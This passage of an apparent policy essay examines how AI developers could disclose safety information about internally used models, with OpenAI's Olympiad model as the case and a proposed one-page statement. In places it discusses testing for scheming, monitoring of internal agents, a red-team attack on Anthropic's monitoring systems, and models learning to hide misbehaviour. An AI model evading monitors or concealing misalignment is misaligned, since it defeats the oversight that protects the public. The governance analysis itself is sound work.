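- **Does the old safety case still hold?** If a substantially more capable model or a serious unforeseen incident has undermined it, the developer sends the regulator a full update within 14 days. If only part of the argument has failed, the developer can update that part, with the same deadline.
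- **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, another is due, though it can largely repeat the previous one when little has changed.

A bug fix or a single new tool would not require a new safety case. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up to a large one.

The 14-day deadline could bring a full report forward by more than two months. If OpenAI's staff had started using the Olympiad model for real work on 19 July 2025, the day of the announcement, the report would have been due by 2 August, five days before OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card. Under a 90-day schedule alone, it could have been due as late as 17 October, a month after the programming finals announcement.

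Developers would argue that using a model internally adds little to the risk from AI systems the public can already use. They would not have to prove that the model poses no risk. This approach reasonably focuses on what is new, but the standard gets looser as companies release riskier models. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry about governance, that a company could excuse its practices by pointing to a competitor with worse ones.

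Delaney and colleagues also ask developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain anything they leave out. Without an explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the testing.

### Who should see it

Three months before the Olympiad, Stix and colleagues had made five recommendations for companies that use highly advanced models internally:

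- extend their safety frameworks to internal use, and test a model for scheming before staff start using it
- write rules on who may use it and for what
- set up a team to test the model and a separate board to decide whether to deploy it
- share key safety information with selected people inside and outside the company
- plan with governments for emergencies

The team would report its results and proposed safeguards to the board, which could approve or refuse internal deployment and ask outside experts for help. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of independent experts to a board of employees. If models became a national security concern, government officials could take over the board's role.

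Only staff and selected government agencies would see the system card. The public would get an outline of the company's safety practices, such as its testing commitments and the existence of the board, because detailed news about a powerful internal model could push rivals to race. Charnock and colleagues would still let the public know in general terms what internal models can do.

The case for withholding information from the public is much weaker once a company has advertised the model. In July 2025, Redwood Research's blog quoted Sam Altman's description of the Olympiad system as "part of our main push towards general intelligence". Any rival inclined to race had already heard the claim most likely to provoke it. Results in other areas could still add to the pressure to race, particularly evidence that the model sped up AI research. A company could reduce that pressure by stating publicly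 whether the model had reached a danger threshold and giving the scores only to officials.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses the passage in the Seoul commitments that asks companies to share with trusted actors what they can't publish. All three groups of researchers favour some version of this split between public and restricted information, but they disagree about what to publish. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could learn from it how to avoid detection. They would allow a public summary of the risks from the model itself, but they advise companies to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

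### Comparing the forms

A developer could publish a full system card with its announcement, add a one-page statement, report periodically on all its internal models, or report confidentially to a regulator or outside evaluator.

| Form | Cost | Trade secrets | Effect on racing | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system card | High | Could reveal a new model family before launch | Gives rivals detailed scores | Barely, while outsiders can't use the model |
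| One-page statement | Low, if it covers only tests already run | Few at stake | Adds little to the announcement | Mainly against later documents |
| Periodic public report | High at first, then lower | Could reveal workflows, though redaction helps | Could reveal a shift of computing to internal research | Anyone can see whether it is late, but not whether it is accurate |
| Confidential report | Similar, plus the work of giving an evaluator access | Safer, if the recipient keeps it secure | Small, unless it leaks | Yes, if the recipient can examine the model |

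A full card would contain the most information about a particular model, but it would be a lot of work for a model that might change within days, as OpenAI's First Proof model did. A card published before the model is released is also harder to check. Kwon and Casper point out that a released product attracts user reports, research and scrutiny from competitors, all of which can expose errors in a developer's account.

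Charnock and colleagues prefer a periodic report on internal use to an extra section in each system card. The extra section would be more convenient, but it would probably focus on how internal models helped build the released one and omit other work, such as research that never led to a product. A periodic report would also continue if companies stopped publishing system cards. The main initial task is compiling an inventory of internal models, and developers could later adapt the confidential summaries they must already give California.

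A periodic report may arrive long after an announcement has shaped opinion, and readers may struggle to tell which of the models it covers won the medal. A one-page statement solves both problems because it appears with the announcement and covers the same model. The statement can't replace the periodic report, because a company would write one only for models it had chosen to advertise.

Confidential reports suit details that are dangerous or commercially valuable. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells officials about a new capability or early findings from its own red-teaming. These briefings can be informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. That flexibility may make companies more forthcoming, but it also lets them decide what officials hear. Confidential reports also don't help readers interpret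 a public claim about a gold medal.

The most sensible arrangement for an advertised model is probably to publish a one-page statement of the main results with the announcement and to put the supporting evidence in regular reports that officials or evaluators can see in full.

### One page for OpenAI's Olympiad model

The four questions may not apply to the model OpenAI announced in July 2025. Charnock and colleagues wrote them for internally deployed models, which they define as those that help with the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, for example by writing training code or generating training data. A model that only its developer can use is "unreleased", but it may not be internally deployed, because the developer might only be testing it. Charnock and colleagues think unreleased models are very likely to end up doing this kind of work, but OpenAI has not said whether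 the Olympiad model did. A statement would have had to clarify this first.

The public record goes only a little way towards answering the four questions.

| Question | What the public record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours monitored and planned responses | General rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anything specific to this model |
| Difference from public models | 35 points at the Olympiad, against 7 for o3 in MathArena's tests, and from August a strong programming result | Biology, hacking and AI research |
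| Safety measures | Nothing | Access limits, monitoring and other controls |
| Human review of training changes | Nothing | The share reviewed and the method |

OpenAI had partly answered one of the four questions, and only for the subjects where its model did well. The model's lack of tools and internet access during the exam doesn't answer any of the others, because it was a condition of the contest and OpenAI may have given the model both at other times. The model's response that it couldn't solve the sixth problem doesn't answer them either, because one good response is no evidence that anyone was watching for bad ones.

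OpenAI's framework is more relevant because it might have covered the model. Stix and colleagues quote a line extending it to "significant agents deployed only internally". Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI considered this model a significant agent, or what it found if it ran the tests.

OpenAI could have taken the opening of a statement from what its staff had already written in public about the model's experimental status and the lack of release plans. Jerry Tworek had also said, according to The Decoder, that the company had simply continued training its general-purpose base models. For the rest of the page, OpenAI would have had to choose between the alternatives below and fill in the blanks:

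- Our staff have / have not used this model for work other than testing. The work was ____.
- We have / have not tested whether it could help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking or AI research. It reached / did not reach our High threshold in ____.
- We watch for ____ in its behaviour. If we see it, we will ____.
- Our new training methods do / do not make its reasoning harder to read.
- It can / cannot reach the internet, our code or its own weights. About ____ people have access, and ____ monitors what it does.
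- A human expert reviews ____% of the changes to our training process, by ____.
- We will update this statement by ____.

The second line goes beyond the four questions, to prevent a developer from describing its model's abilities without mentioning any dangerous ones. "We have not tested" would be an acceptable and informative answer. METR argued in January 2025 that developers should at least test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company. If readers learned that staff were already using an untested model, they would know that OpenAI had fallen short of that standard.

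The disclosure has a line about training methods because Altman had written that the model used new research techniques. OpenAI understandably wanted to keep those secret. But Delaney and colleagues treat new training methods as a reason for a new report if the methods make misalignment harder to rule out, for instance if a model no longer reasons in human language. OpenAI could have said whether its techniques did this without describing them.

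The strongest practical objection is that the people involved were busy. Sequoia Capital describes a team of three who reached the gold-medal standard in two months, and it would have been unreasonable to expect them to write a system card in time for the announcement as well. But they need not have written the page themselves, since Charnock and colleagues leave open whether lawyers, technical staff or a dedicated team should handle reporting. OpenAI's safety staff would have known most of the answers if they had already tested the model, and most of the answers would have been short if they hadn't.

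The percentage of training changes that an expert reviews is the hardest item to justify making public. It concerns the whole company more than this model, and a rival could use it to estimate how far OpenAI had automated its research. If OpenAI had objected only to this item, it could reasonably have given the figure to a regulator instead.

### What outside access would add

OpenAI could have filled in every blank and still misled its readers. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its models' risks if no outsider can check. They expect the written record to discourage this, which is plausible for a model that eventually goes on sale but much less so for one that is never released. A false assurance could also do more harm than silence, because people might rely on it.

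Delaney and colleagues also caution that reporting can't replace technical safeguards and is only as valuable as a regulator's ability to assess what it receives. Other industries depend less on companies' own accounts. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, with real-time access to monitoring data.

An outsider with access can test a claim that readers would otherwise have to take on trust. For example, a company could truthfully write that it monitors its internal agents even if the monitoring had flaws. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A one-page statement listing those systems would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned about the vulnerabilities from it.

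METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to look for problems of this kind more systematically. METR would analyse whether a company's agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. It would also study internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The last question is especially hard to answer from a company's summary, because a clean record could mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned not to show bad behaviour.

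Access can also reveal how much a company has simplified for the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was defensible but sounded more certain than the evidence justified.

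Evaluators have to accept limits in return for access. In its 2026 assessment of four developers, METR saw the companies' most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. But it acknowledged that the need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions, including how hard to push back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about offending developers.

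Secrecy remains a problem even when the evaluator can publish its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore knew that important evidence was missing, which they could not have learned from a statement written by Anthropic alone.
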